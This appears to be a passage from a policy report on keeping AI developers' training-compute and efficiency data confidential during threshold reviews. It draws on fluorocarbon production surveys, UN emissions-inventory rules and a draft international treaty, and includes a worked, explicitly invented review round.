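After governments agreed to limit these gases in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the main producers set up the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which continued publishing the survey. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* (1997) covers nine gases, including several replacements for CFCs.

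It is unclear whether the survey ever required a minimum number of companies before publishing a total. The 1982 report doesn't mention one. For three of the less common CFCs, AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* gives a single cumulative figure for all the years before 1980. Perhaps so few companies made them that yearly totals could have revealed individual companies' figures, but the table doesn't give a reason.

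The published totals would have met the IPCC's rules on sources. A reviewer who asked for the source would have received the accountants' report, which was already public, but would have had no right to see the questionnaires.

### Why coverage collapsed

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises governments on the Montreal Protocol. TEAP's *Task Force on Emissions Discrepancies Report* (2006) compares the AFEAS totals with the production that governments reported to the UN. The table gives the AFEAS total as a percentage of the UN total.

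| Gas | 1989 | 1995 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 85.5% | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| CFC-12 | 79.6% | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| HCFC-22, a replacement gas | 91.1% | 74.2% | 55.9% |

This could happen without any company leaving the survey. Between 1989 and 2003 the participants' output of CFC-11 fell by 99%, from about 302,000 tonnes to 3,100, as rich countries phased it out. Developing countries had more time to comply, and their production rose from about 21,000 tonnes in 1989 to a peak of 46,000 in 1997, then fell to 22,000 in 2003. Russia's producers and most of those in China, India and South Korea did not take part in the survey. The survey still covered nearly all production of newer gases, including at least 97% of HFCs in the early 2000s.

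The table of "global" production gives 9,900 tonnes of CFC-11 for 2000, while governments reported about 44,000. Anyone who used the table without checking its coverage could have badly underestimated production. A pool of compute data could lose coverage in the same way if its members agreed to limit their training runs and other developers did not. The custodian should therefore publish an estimate of coverage beside every total.

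The industry's figures could also expose errors in the official ones. For 1992 the AFEAS total for HCFC-22 was 26% higher than the UN total, which should have been impossible, since the AFEAS companies were only part of the world industry. TEAP thinks an important producing country probably under-reported. Catching such errors is a good reason to keep a voluntary pool running even where the law already requires reports.

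### Checking the totals against the air

Scientists could check the fluorocarbon figures because the gases end up in the air and stay there for years. Several networks measure their concentration. From the change in concentration and the gas's lifetime, meaning the average time before it breaks down, scientists can work out emissions:

emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

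If the air holds 5,000 units of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years, about 100 units break down in a year. If the total falls by only 40 units that year, emissions must have been about 60 units. The 2005 assessment that TEAP summarises put the uncertainty of emissions estimates made this way at about 10% for CFC-11 and between 1% and 6% for other long-lived gases in this family.

The result is a figure for emissions, but the companies had reported production. Propellant in a spray can escapes almost at once, but the gas in a refrigerator or a foam panel may stay there for decades. In 2003 old products were still leaking, so the world emitted about 88,000 tonnes of CFC-11 while making only about 25,000. Scientists therefore needed to know what customers used the gas for. AFEAS's *HCFC-22 Production and release data* assumes that in the shortest-lived uses, mainly open-cell foam, 83% of the gas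 escapes in the year of manufacture and the rest in the next. In the longest-lived uses, it assumes that only 2% escapes each year. If a company put 100 tonnes in the wrong category, its estimated emissions for the first year could be wrong by 81 tonnes even if its production figure was exact.

The measurements gave the industry a reason to improve its data. In September 1982, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1982) explained that accurate release estimates had become more important as the record of measurements grew longer, and that its panel had re-examined how it sorted production by use. According to the 2005 assessment, concentrations calculated from production figures were "a good match with observations until recently". *Recent changes in the production and global atmospheric emissions of chlorodifluoromethane (HCFC-22)* (2006), published in *Atmospheric Environment*, reconciled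 sales of the gas with measurements and found that users were containing it better.

By 2006, atmospheric measurements implied higher CFC-11 emissions than the production and use figures could explain. TEAP considered three possible reasons: foam might leak faster than experts had assumed, countries might be using more of the gas than they reported, or the gas might last longer in the air than the calculation assumed. The measurements showed that at least one figure was wrong, but not which one. Better sales data might have helped, but nobody had ever fully explained how AFEAS assigned sales to uses, and some gas went to distributors who could have sold it for any purpose.

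Confidentiality still hampers this work. Factories produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product of making HCFC-22. They are supposed to destroy most of it, but measurements imply emissions far above what countries report, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. One official told the outlet that the amounts countries say they have destroyed are "taken at the face value". EIA, an environmental campaign group, says industry confidentiality has severely limited TEAP's ability to trace the sources. Atmospheric measurements can show that a reported total is wrong, but investigators need the records that companies withhold to identify who is responsible.

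### Secret figures in national greenhouse gas inventories

Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), developed countries submit yearly inventories of their emissions, and teams of foreign experts review them. UNFCCC guidelines call for as much detail as possible but allow a country to combine figures to protect business or military secrets. A country with only one aluminium company, for example, can merge that company's emissions with those of other metal producers.

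The UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) found that 13 countries had claimed confidentiality or combined figures to protect it between 2000 and 2002. They did this most often for metal production and the chemical industry, with six countries each. The secretariat, the convention's permanent staff, considered the amount of confidential data small. It drafted rules for handling the data, and governments adopted a version of them in December 2003.

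UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003) contains the adopted rules. A government that wants to protect a figure sends a signed notice stating its legal grounds. It then submits the figure separately, on paper only, and the secretariat keeps it in a locked place. Every member of a review team signs an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy continuing after the work ends. The secretariat must warn reviewers that they could be personally liable for a leak, and must exclude any expert with a known potential conflict of interest over the data. A government can also keep the figure in its own country and show it to visiting reviewers under its own supervision and procedures.

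Far fewer people see the data than under the IPCC's rules. The secretariat wanted to restrict access further, to each team's leaders, the specialists in industrial processes and others who needed it. The reviewers do get the figure itself, so they can check the calculation behind a published total, which users of the AFEAS reports could not do.

The main documented problem was access for reviewers working from home. The secretariat could not protect papers it mailed to them, so it proposed that they receive none. It argued that little would be lost, because home-based reviews took place only in the two years after a visit to the country. Governments were evidently not satisfied, since a UNFCCC decision invited them to suggest, by February 2004, how reviewers could get access when they were neither in the country nor at the secretariat's offices.

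The code has two other weaknesses. A government must give its legal grounds for secrecy, but the code gives no one the power to reject its claim. Under the AI Act, the Commission can reject such claims in cases that involve fines. The code also bars confidential information from review reports. The secretariat's draft paper had proposed that each report at least note that the team had considered such information and give any relevant conclusions. A threshold review body should require the same.

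Even so, the arrangement has lasted. The UNFCCC procedures for reviews under the Paris Agreement build on the 2003 decision, and UNFCCC guidance for lead reviewers cites that decision as the origin of the undertakings they sign.

The signed agreement, the exclusion of conflicted experts and the supervised reading room would all be useful for reviewing training logs. Paper copies would not, since reviewers need to run calculations on the logs. Developers should not supervise the reading room, because their staff could see which entries interested the reviewers.

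*Global and European HFC reported emissions*, from an industry body, compares the HFC emissions that countries reported for 2019 with those that scientists inferred from measurements of the air. Reported emissions were only 31% of the inferred total. Much of the gap came from countries that did not have to file detailed yearly reports. Secrecy in the inventories of Europe, the United States and Australia was not the main reason, because regional studies had found no evidence that any of them was under-reporting its total HFC emissions.

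### When five companies are too few

Pooling data from 20 companies can conceal each company's figure fairly well, but frontier AI has fewer companies and they are very unequal in size. Suppose five developers report their yearly training compute to a custodian: A used 50 units, B 30, C 4, D 2 and E 1. The custodian publishes the total, 87.

B subtracts its own figure of 30 from the total and learns that the other four companies used 57 between them. A, its main rival, cannot have used more than that. A's confidential figure is 50, so B's upper limit is 14% above it. The table shows how close others could get to A's figure.

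| Who does the subtraction | What they subtract | Upper limit for A | Excess over the true 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 0 | 87 | 74% |
| C | 4 | 83 | 66% |
| B | 30 | 57 | 14% |
| B and C together | 34 | 53 | 6% |

B can estimate A's compute more closely than any other single reader because it has the largest figure to subtract from the total. After that subtraction, only the compute of the other contributors, here 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, obscures A's figure. Statistical agencies use this remainder to test whether a total is safe to publish. Under a 15% rule, a total is unsafe if the remainder is below 15% of the largest contribution. The remainder of 7 is below 7.5, which is 15% of A's 50, so the custodian cannot publish the total of 87.

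A sixth developer with half a unit would bring the remainder to exactly 7.5 and the total would pass, although the upper limit B can calculate for A's figure would rise only from 57 to 57.5. B may also know more than its own figure. If C, D and E release their models' weights, outsiders can estimate their compute, and B can subtract another 7 to get A's figure almost exactly.

The EPA uses a different test for the greenhouse gas data it collects from American companies. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2014) proposed that at least three unrelated companies or facilities must contribute to a total, and EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting* gives the final minimum as four. The test also caps the percentage of the total that any one owner can account for, and sets another cap for any two owners combined. It must also be impossible to work out a company's figure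 by combining the total with other available data. The five developers would meet the minimum number, but A accounts for 57% of their total, and A and B together for 92%, so the total would probably fail one of the percentage limits.

The EPA keeps both percentages secret. If rivals knew the limit for one company, and a total reappeared after a year's absence, they could infer that the largest company's share had fallen below that limit. In the example of the five developers, suppose everyone knows about the 15% rule and the custodian publishes nothing. B can infer that the remainder is less than 15% of A's figure. If B estimates the remainder at 7, A must have used more than 7 ÷ 0.15, or about 47 units. Keeping the percentage secret prevents this inference, but outsiders then cannot check whether the custodian applied its test consistently.

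Publishing several totals can also reveal one that was withheld. If a custodian published a world total and totals for every country but one, anyone could calculate the missing total by subtraction. To prevent this, the EPA withholds at least one more figure. For AI, where two countries have most of the leading developers, withholding a second figure would often leave only the world total.

### Ranges, rounding, delay and consent

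The custodian could publish a range instead of a total. If it announced that the five developers had used between 50 and 100 units, B could conclude only that the others had used between 20 and 70. Rounding to the nearest ten would reveal more. The published figure would be 90, so B would know that the true total was between 85 and 95, and its upper limit for A would rise to 65, which is 30% above the true figure. Neither method makes the total much less useful to a threshold review, because thresholds are usually set in powers of ten. Over several years, though, if the rounded total moved from 80 to 90, readers could tell roughly when the true total had passed 85.

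Delaying publication protects A's current plans, because training runs grow so fast that a rival who learned A's total a year late would know little about what A was doing now. It doesn't protect A's past figures. A review body could use the exact total at once and publish it later, but outsiders could then check the decision only after it had taken effect. Averages over several years, which the EPA's regulations also mention, hide year-to-year changes. They don't solve the problem of unequal size, because if A is always 50 out of 87, B can do the same subtraction on the average.

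Consent is the simplest remedy in this example. Only A needs to agree, because the 15% rule already protects the others. For instance, A could subtract its own 50 from the total and work out that B's figure is at most 37, but that is 23% too high. EPA regulations encourage officials to ask whether a company will agree to disclosure. If A could refuse each year, though, it might agree only when the total suited it, so the custodian should ask once for consent covering several years. If the EPA believes a total is safe to publish, it doesn't need the companies' consent, but it must tell each company what it plans to publish and allow at least ten days for a court challenge.

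The best default seems to be to publish a rounded total at once, with its coverage stated, and the exact figure after a year or two if A agrees. The data custodian proposed in the Carnegie and Oxford workshop paper could do this fairly easily. Totals for each type of use, such as pre-training, post-training and experiments, would be harder to protect, because one developer might account for nearly all of one type.

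### Chips, electricity and the missing measurement of efficiency

Outsiders would also want physical evidence that the developers had reported honestly. Unlike fluorocarbons, computation leaves no trace in the atmosphere, but it needs chips and electricity, which other companies supply.

Chip sales set an upper limit on compute. Suppose sales records show that the five developers own the equivalent of a million A100 chips. Running all year at 40% of their peak speed, these could perform about 3.9 × 10^27 operations. If the developers reported 8.7 × 10^27 FLOP, they must have used other chips as well. But if they reported 8.7 × 10^26 and had really used three times as much, the sales records could not reveal it, because the chips might have been idle or running models for customers. Atmospheric measurements were a better check on fluorocarbon figures in this respect, because they could reveal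 unreported emissions.

Comparing sales with purchases can also reveal errors. Worldwide production of a gas should roughly equal the amount that countries report consuming, and TEAP compared the two. From 1989 to 2004, countries reported consuming 70,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than they reported making, which pointed to mistakes, probably in developing countries' reports. A custodian could similarly compare what chip makers sold with what developers and cloud companies bought. Resale, smuggling and rented computers would complicate the comparison.

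Electricity use shows whether the chips are running. A million A100s at 400 watts each would draw 400 megawatts, not counting cooling, which a utility would almost certainly notice. A reviewer would also need to know the type of chip to convert electricity into operations, since newer chips perform more operations for the same energy. Even then, the reviewer could not tell from electricity use whether the chips were training models or doing other work. CFC researchers had a similar problem when they knew how much gas a company had sold but not whether it was in spray cans or refrigerators. For AI the difference can be large, as OpenAI's research spending shows.

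Even perfect records of chips and electricity would not measure algorithmic efficiency, because they show how much compute a developer used, not how capable the resulting model is. If two developers each trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on identical chips, their chip purchases and electricity bills would be the same even if one had a method five times as efficient. A developer could double its efficiency without buying another chip, whereas a fluorocarbon producer that doubled its output would eventually add more gas to the air.

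Someone would have to test the two models to detect the difference. A reviewer could then estimate the efficiency multiplier as the public studies do, but with verified compute totals. This would catch a developer that claimed a modest multiplier while its models improved much faster than its compute. The other weaknesses of those studies would remain, and the reviewer would need access to any unreleased model to test it.

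## A draft treaty's technical body and one review round worked through

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. It would let an international body both verify a developer's compute and test its models. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their draft is still useful because it describes a threshold review body in enough detail to show where one might fail.

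### The thresholds and who could change them

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models but might be able to stop major modifications.

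The ban would start at a tenth of the compute that brings extra duties in the EU and a hundredth of California's figure, and neither law prohibits training runs above its threshold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight other proposals for international agreements and note that only some name a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set them low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

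A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds. The United States and China would form an Executive Council above it, and either could veto a change. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Other governments could recommend amendments to the treaty, and the Council would have to consider them but could reject them.

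The body would have far better evidence than any reviewer has now. Before each run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the training code, the training data and the planned compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could ask for copies of the model during and after training and test them, and the draft names these tests as a basis for revising the thresholds. Because governments would report each run before it began, the reports would include runs that developers later abandoned. The reports would not include comparisons of methods that took less than 10^22 FLOP.

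The tests would also miss new methods invented in secret, because supervised runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft restricts research on more efficient training. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the efficiency multiplier would be 1 and the threshold would never need to change. Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite the restrictions, and they warn that it can come in jumps, since the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

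Reviewers would have to learn of such a jump from informers, interviews with researchers, or developers who reported an accidental discovery. But a developer who reported a much better method might be admitting to research that the treaty restricts. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe-harbour arrangements, which protect people who disclose a risk from legal consequences. The draft protects informers and requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but it does not clearly promise the developer immunity. It should, because learning about the discovery is more valuable than punishing the developer who reports it.

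### Trade secrets under the draft

The technical body's staff would examine training data under supervision, with a record of who looked at what, and could not take data or storage devices away. The body would have a general duty to protect commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues borrow this duty from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The agency still publishes regular, detailed reports, so an inspectorate can protect secrets and report on its work.

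But Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If France's Mistral reported a supervised run, two governments with much larger AI industries would get the body's files on it. Under Article XIII, by contrast, the body "may provide a summary" of its test results to governments and must keep sensitive information secure. It is unclear how the two articles fit together. Scher and colleagues think the two powers would insist on checking everything for themselves, and they are probably right. Developers in other countries would have good reason to hand over as little as possible.

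### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Publishing the evidence for a lower threshold can help people evade it. Suppose a developer finds a training method five times as efficient as anyone else's. The body lowers the threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and publishes the method so that everyone can check the factor of five.

A group that has hidden 200 H100s, NVIDIA chips that each perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a month at 40% of that speed. With the published method, that is enough to train the model the original threshold was meant to prevent, while the old methods would produce a model well short of it. The lower threshold would not stop the group, because it never intended to comply.

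Before publication, only one developer could reach the dangerous capability with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the body knew which one. Keeping the method secret could protect the threshold for a year or two, but not forever, because others may discover the method independently.

Even the new threshold reveals some information. If a body had divided its threshold by about 3 each year and then divided it by 15, researchers would conclude that somebody had found a large improvement, and knowing that such an improvement is possible makes it easier to find. The body could hide the jump by spreading the reduction over several rounds, but the threshold would be too high in the meantime.

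The draft forbids governments to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, which could include techniques that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. Whether such secrecy is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

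In practice, a body has to decide how much it can publish without revealing the method. The workshop participants wanted to share general insights widely and keep the details for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its numbers, and less sensitive. The reverse is true for training efficiency, where the number is fairly safe to publish but a competitor or a hidden project would want to know how the method works.

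### Reasons to understate or overstate efficiency

A developer that wants to keep training large models benefits if the body underestimates the developer's efficiency, because the threshold then stays higher. The developer could submit only its least efficient runs, or compare its newest method with last month's instead of last year's.

Some developers would instead have an interest in exaggerating their efficiency to bring the threshold down. Under the draft, companies could keep running their existing models, so a company with a strong model would lose little from a low threshold, and newcomers would be unable to train a competitor. The company could exaggerate its efficiency by choosing a weak old method as the baseline, or by leaving out the compute of a larger teacher model. An auditor who looked only for understatement would miss these exaggerations.

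*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways companies control information about risk. It also lists seven kinds of policy response. The table applies the paper's categories to data on efficiency.

| What the company controls | How it might look in a threshold review | A possible response |
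|---|---|---|
| Which information exists | It never compares its old and new methods at full scale | Require the experiment |
| Who can see it | It labels whole logs as trade secrets, or tells staff not to discuss them | Limit claims of confidentiality and protect informers |
| Whether people believe it | It pays for studies that attack the highest public estimates | Have independent scientists do the assessment |
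| Whether anyone admits it | Its managers avoid writing down that a method has made the threshold obsolete | Give internal risk assessments some legal protection |

Requiring an experiment is the most useful of these responses for a threshold review, because a right to see documents doesn't help if the company deliberately avoided creating them.

### Reading silence as bad news

A technical body might not have to force developers to open their records. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a paper by Paul Milgrom from the same year developed the theory that companies will often reveal even mediocre results voluntarily. An article on VoxEU explains the theory with restaurant hygiene grades. A restaurant with an A will display it. Customers then assume that a restaurant without a sign has a B or worse, so the restaurants with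 a B display theirs to avoid being taken for a C. This continues until only the restaurants with the worst grade display nothing, and customers can infer what that grade is.

Suppose five developers have efficiency multipliers of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 60, and each wants the body to believe its own is low. If none of them showed their records, the body would assume the average, 21, for each. The developers at 3, 6 and 12 would do better by showing their records. The average of the remaining two is 42, so the developer at 24 would show its records as well. The body would then know that the last one was at 60.

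The result holds only if companies cannot lie without being caught, disclosure does them little harm, and the audience knows that they have the information. Training records do not meet these conditions very well. An audit makes lying harder, and confidential handling makes disclosure less harmful, but a small developer may never have measured its efficiency.

The audience must also be suspicious of silence, and people tend not to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when the other player said nothing. Their guesses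 improved when the experimenters told them how often players had revealed each number.

A written rule would make the suspicion automatic. If a developer withheld its data, the body would assume the high public estimate of 60, and that developer's threshold would fall from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP after one year. The body should also publish the names of developers that withhold data.

The rule limits only the silent developer, which avoids two problems. If one company's silence lowered the threshold for everybody, a company could hold back its rivals by saying nothing. If other companies' records could raise the threshold for everybody, a secretive company could benefit from their openness without contributing.

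The rule would not deal with a developer whose true multiplier was 100. That developer's limit ought to be 10^22 FLOP, so it would do better to stay silent and accept 1.7 × 10^22. The rule therefore needs to be enforced with inspections and fines. Discrediting the highest public estimate would also be worth a great deal of money, so the body should fix the figure before it asks for data. Small developers without records could take an agreed test instead.

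### An invented round, starting from 10^24 FLOP

This round is invented. It assumes that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP has been in force for a year, that developers have kept improving their methods, and that governments want the threshold to stay at the same level of capability. The range of public estimates, 3 to 60, is real, but the confidential result of 6 to 12 is made up.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Threshold after one year |
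|---|---|---|
| Public only | 3 to 60 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Public and confidential | 6 to 12 | 1.7 × 10^23 to 8.3 × 10^22 |

The highest threshold is 20 times the lowest on the public evidence, but only twice the lowest on the full evidence. Developers that open their records get a threshold 5 to 10 times higher than the default of 1.7 × 10^22, which gives them a strong reason to take part.

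The next table gives a possible timetable. It departs from the MIRI draft by giving no government an automatic right to everything.

| Step | Weeks | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1–2 | A secure unit at the technical body sees the logs of every run above 10^22 FLOP. The public sees which developers submitted. |
| Audit | 3–6 | A separate team for each developer sees its chip records, its unreleased models and its staff. |
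| Rerun | 7–10 | A few engineers see the training code. Each developer sees the results for its own methods. |
| Expert review | 11–13 | Twelve cleared experts from six governments see the audits, the test results and a general description of each method. |
| Public summary | 14 | Everyone sees both estimates, how the body calculated them, how much of the industry they cover and any dissent. |
| Government decision | 15–16 | Governments see the summary and can question the experts. The public sees the votes and the reasons. |
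| Later release | After two years | Everyone sees the compute, test scores and gains behind the estimate, but not the methods. |

The most likely failure at the start is an incomplete submission. A developer could leave out a run, or overwhelm the unit with thousands of minor ones. Advance notice of large runs would give the unit a list to check the submission against, and the default would apply to any developer whose records had serious gaps.

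The audit could miss a deliberate fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies, with deeper access to matters such as training processes and how compute is divided. The body should state which level its audit reached, so that nobody mistakes a partial check for a guarantee.

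The rerun lets engineers check that the log is accurate and measure the multiplier directly. To check the log, they can repeat short stretches of a declared run, for instance by restarting from a saved copy of the model and checking that the result matches the next saved copy. To measure the multiplier, they take as a reference an existing model that used 10^24 FLOP and last year's methods, then train new models with the new methods until one matches it. If that takes 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the multiplier is about 9. A run of 8.3 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for two and a half to five days, so the body could do several. These runs would measure efficiency at the scale where the new threshold will apply, which public experiments have not done.

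These runs need a data centre that every party trusts not to leak. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". The engineers who run the tests would also learn the industry's most valuable secrets, so they would need the same long ban on working for a developer that a custodian's specialists would face. If the agreement restricted efficiency research, the body would need an exemption, because its own tests would be efficiency research.

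The main danger in the expert review is that someone will leave with a company's confidential method. Reviewers need the baseline, the tests, the compute counts and the auditors' doubts to judge whether a comparison was fair, but they don't need the code. An expert who suspects a trick in the method could ask the engineers to run another test. Governments might also appoint people who will defend a national company, which is one reason to publish dissents, with the experts' names if they consent.

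The public summary must give both estimates, because outsiders who saw only the range of 6 to 12 could not tell how much of the result depended on confidential data. With both ranges, they can see that the confidential evidence narrowed the public range without contradicting it. If the confidential tests had produced a multiplier of 1.5, below the entire public range, readers would have reason to demand an explanation. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The body would have to pool the figures carefully, because a range that ran from the lowest result to the highest would reveal two companies' exact figures.

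Governments would have to choose between 8.3 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on whether they worry more about setting the threshold too low or too high. They might not agree on either, since the draft's rules let either power veto any reduction. The threshold would then stay at 10^24 FLOP, which is 6 to 12 times too high, and the gap would keep growing. It would be better to agree in advance that the threshold falls by a factor of 3 each year, the lowest public estimate, unless the Council decides otherwise. A deadlock would then produce a threshold of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. The technical body should also adjust for its own delay, because at a multiplier of 6 to 12 a year, the right threshold would fall by a further factor of 1.7 to 2.1 during a 16-week round.

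A lower threshold would also conflict with other limits in the agreement. At 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the limit on new training runs would be below the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models, which makes no sense. The limit on unsupervised chips is a bigger problem. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring because these would take an estimated two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 8.3 × 10^22 in two months. To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to start monitoring anyone with more than one chip.

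Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a threshold falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The technical body could therefore estimate the multiplier correctly and still recommend a threshold that no government could enforce. Its summary should state the lowest threshold that inspectors could enforce.

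The later release would let outsiders check the body's arithmetic and the accuracy of its past estimates. A two-year delay makes most figures harmless when methods are improving quickly, but it might not be enough under a halt. If research stopped, today's best method could still be the best in twenty years, and just as useful to a hidden project. The body should release the numbers on schedule and review the methods separately.

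### Secure computing and cryptographic proofs

Several technologies could reduce the number of people who have to see a secret. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from everyone, including the machine's owner. The developer could load its training logs, and the body could load a program that calculates the multiplier. Both could inspect the program beforehand, and only the multiplier would come out. The same technique could show that the model under test is the one the developer uses.

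A cryptographic proof of training would go further by letting the developer prove that a particular model came from a declared run without revealing the data or the code. That would confirm the compute figure, but not that the developer had declared all its runs or chosen a fair baseline. A trusted execution environment would calculate a wrong multiplier from a selective set of logs, and either technology would still require the audit.

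Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include reruns. The MIRI draft includes reruns but not cryptographic proofs, and it relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access.

Secure computing is not ready to replace locked rooms. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the mechanisms they had studied needed years of research. They expected simple versions of trusted execution to arrive soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years, and had seen no significant progress since that estimate. A review body that started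 work today should plan to use locked rooms, with secure computing as an extra safeguard.

An AI system could also read the records and report only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. This may be the quickest of these methods to introduce, since it needs no new chips. But the companies under review make the most capable systems, and a developer could hardly accept a rival's model as its auditor.

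### Governments without cleared experts

In the invented round, six governments have experts taking part. A serious objection is that the other governments would have to accept a threshold that binds their own companies and universities, based on the judgment of people they did not choose. Wealthy countries with AI industries would supply most of the experts, and countries that already suspect the rules of protecting the leaders' advantage would find it hard to rule that out. The MIRI draft would worsen this problem, because two governments would see everything and others would see sensitive information only if those two invited them.

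Giving every government a seat would solve the problem of trust and create one of secrecy. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking a method in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

1 − 0.99^(number of people)

If each expert independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 experts and 86% with 193, one for each member of the UN. The 1% is a guess, and some governments' experts would be under much more pressure to leak than others, but any plausible figure gives a similar pattern.

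Governments could instead share experts. Each region might nominate two of the twelve for a limited term, and the body could pay for training and security checks in countries that lack them. An expert from Kenya could report to all African governments on whether the process was fair, without describing the methods. This would work only if the governments in a region trusted one another more than they trusted the United States or China, and some do not.

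A right of challenge would also help. Any government could ask the experts a question or request one more test, and the body would have to publish a reply. A government that suspected a weak baseline could ask for a rerun with a different one and see the new multiplier without seeing the code. It would need someone who knew enough to ask a good question, but such a person is much easier to find than a cleared specialist in large training runs, and the government could also get ideas from any academic who had read the public summary.

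The public-only estimate is the best protection for governments that cannot see the confidential data. Their own scientists can recalculate it, and they can refuse to accept any threshold outside the public range until the body explains itself. In the invented round, they would still have to trust the body a good deal, because the public evidence allows any threshold from 1.7 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a dishonest body could choose any value in that range. Better public research would narrow the range. A review body could pay for some of it, as long as the researchers measured the effects of known methods and did not look for new ones.
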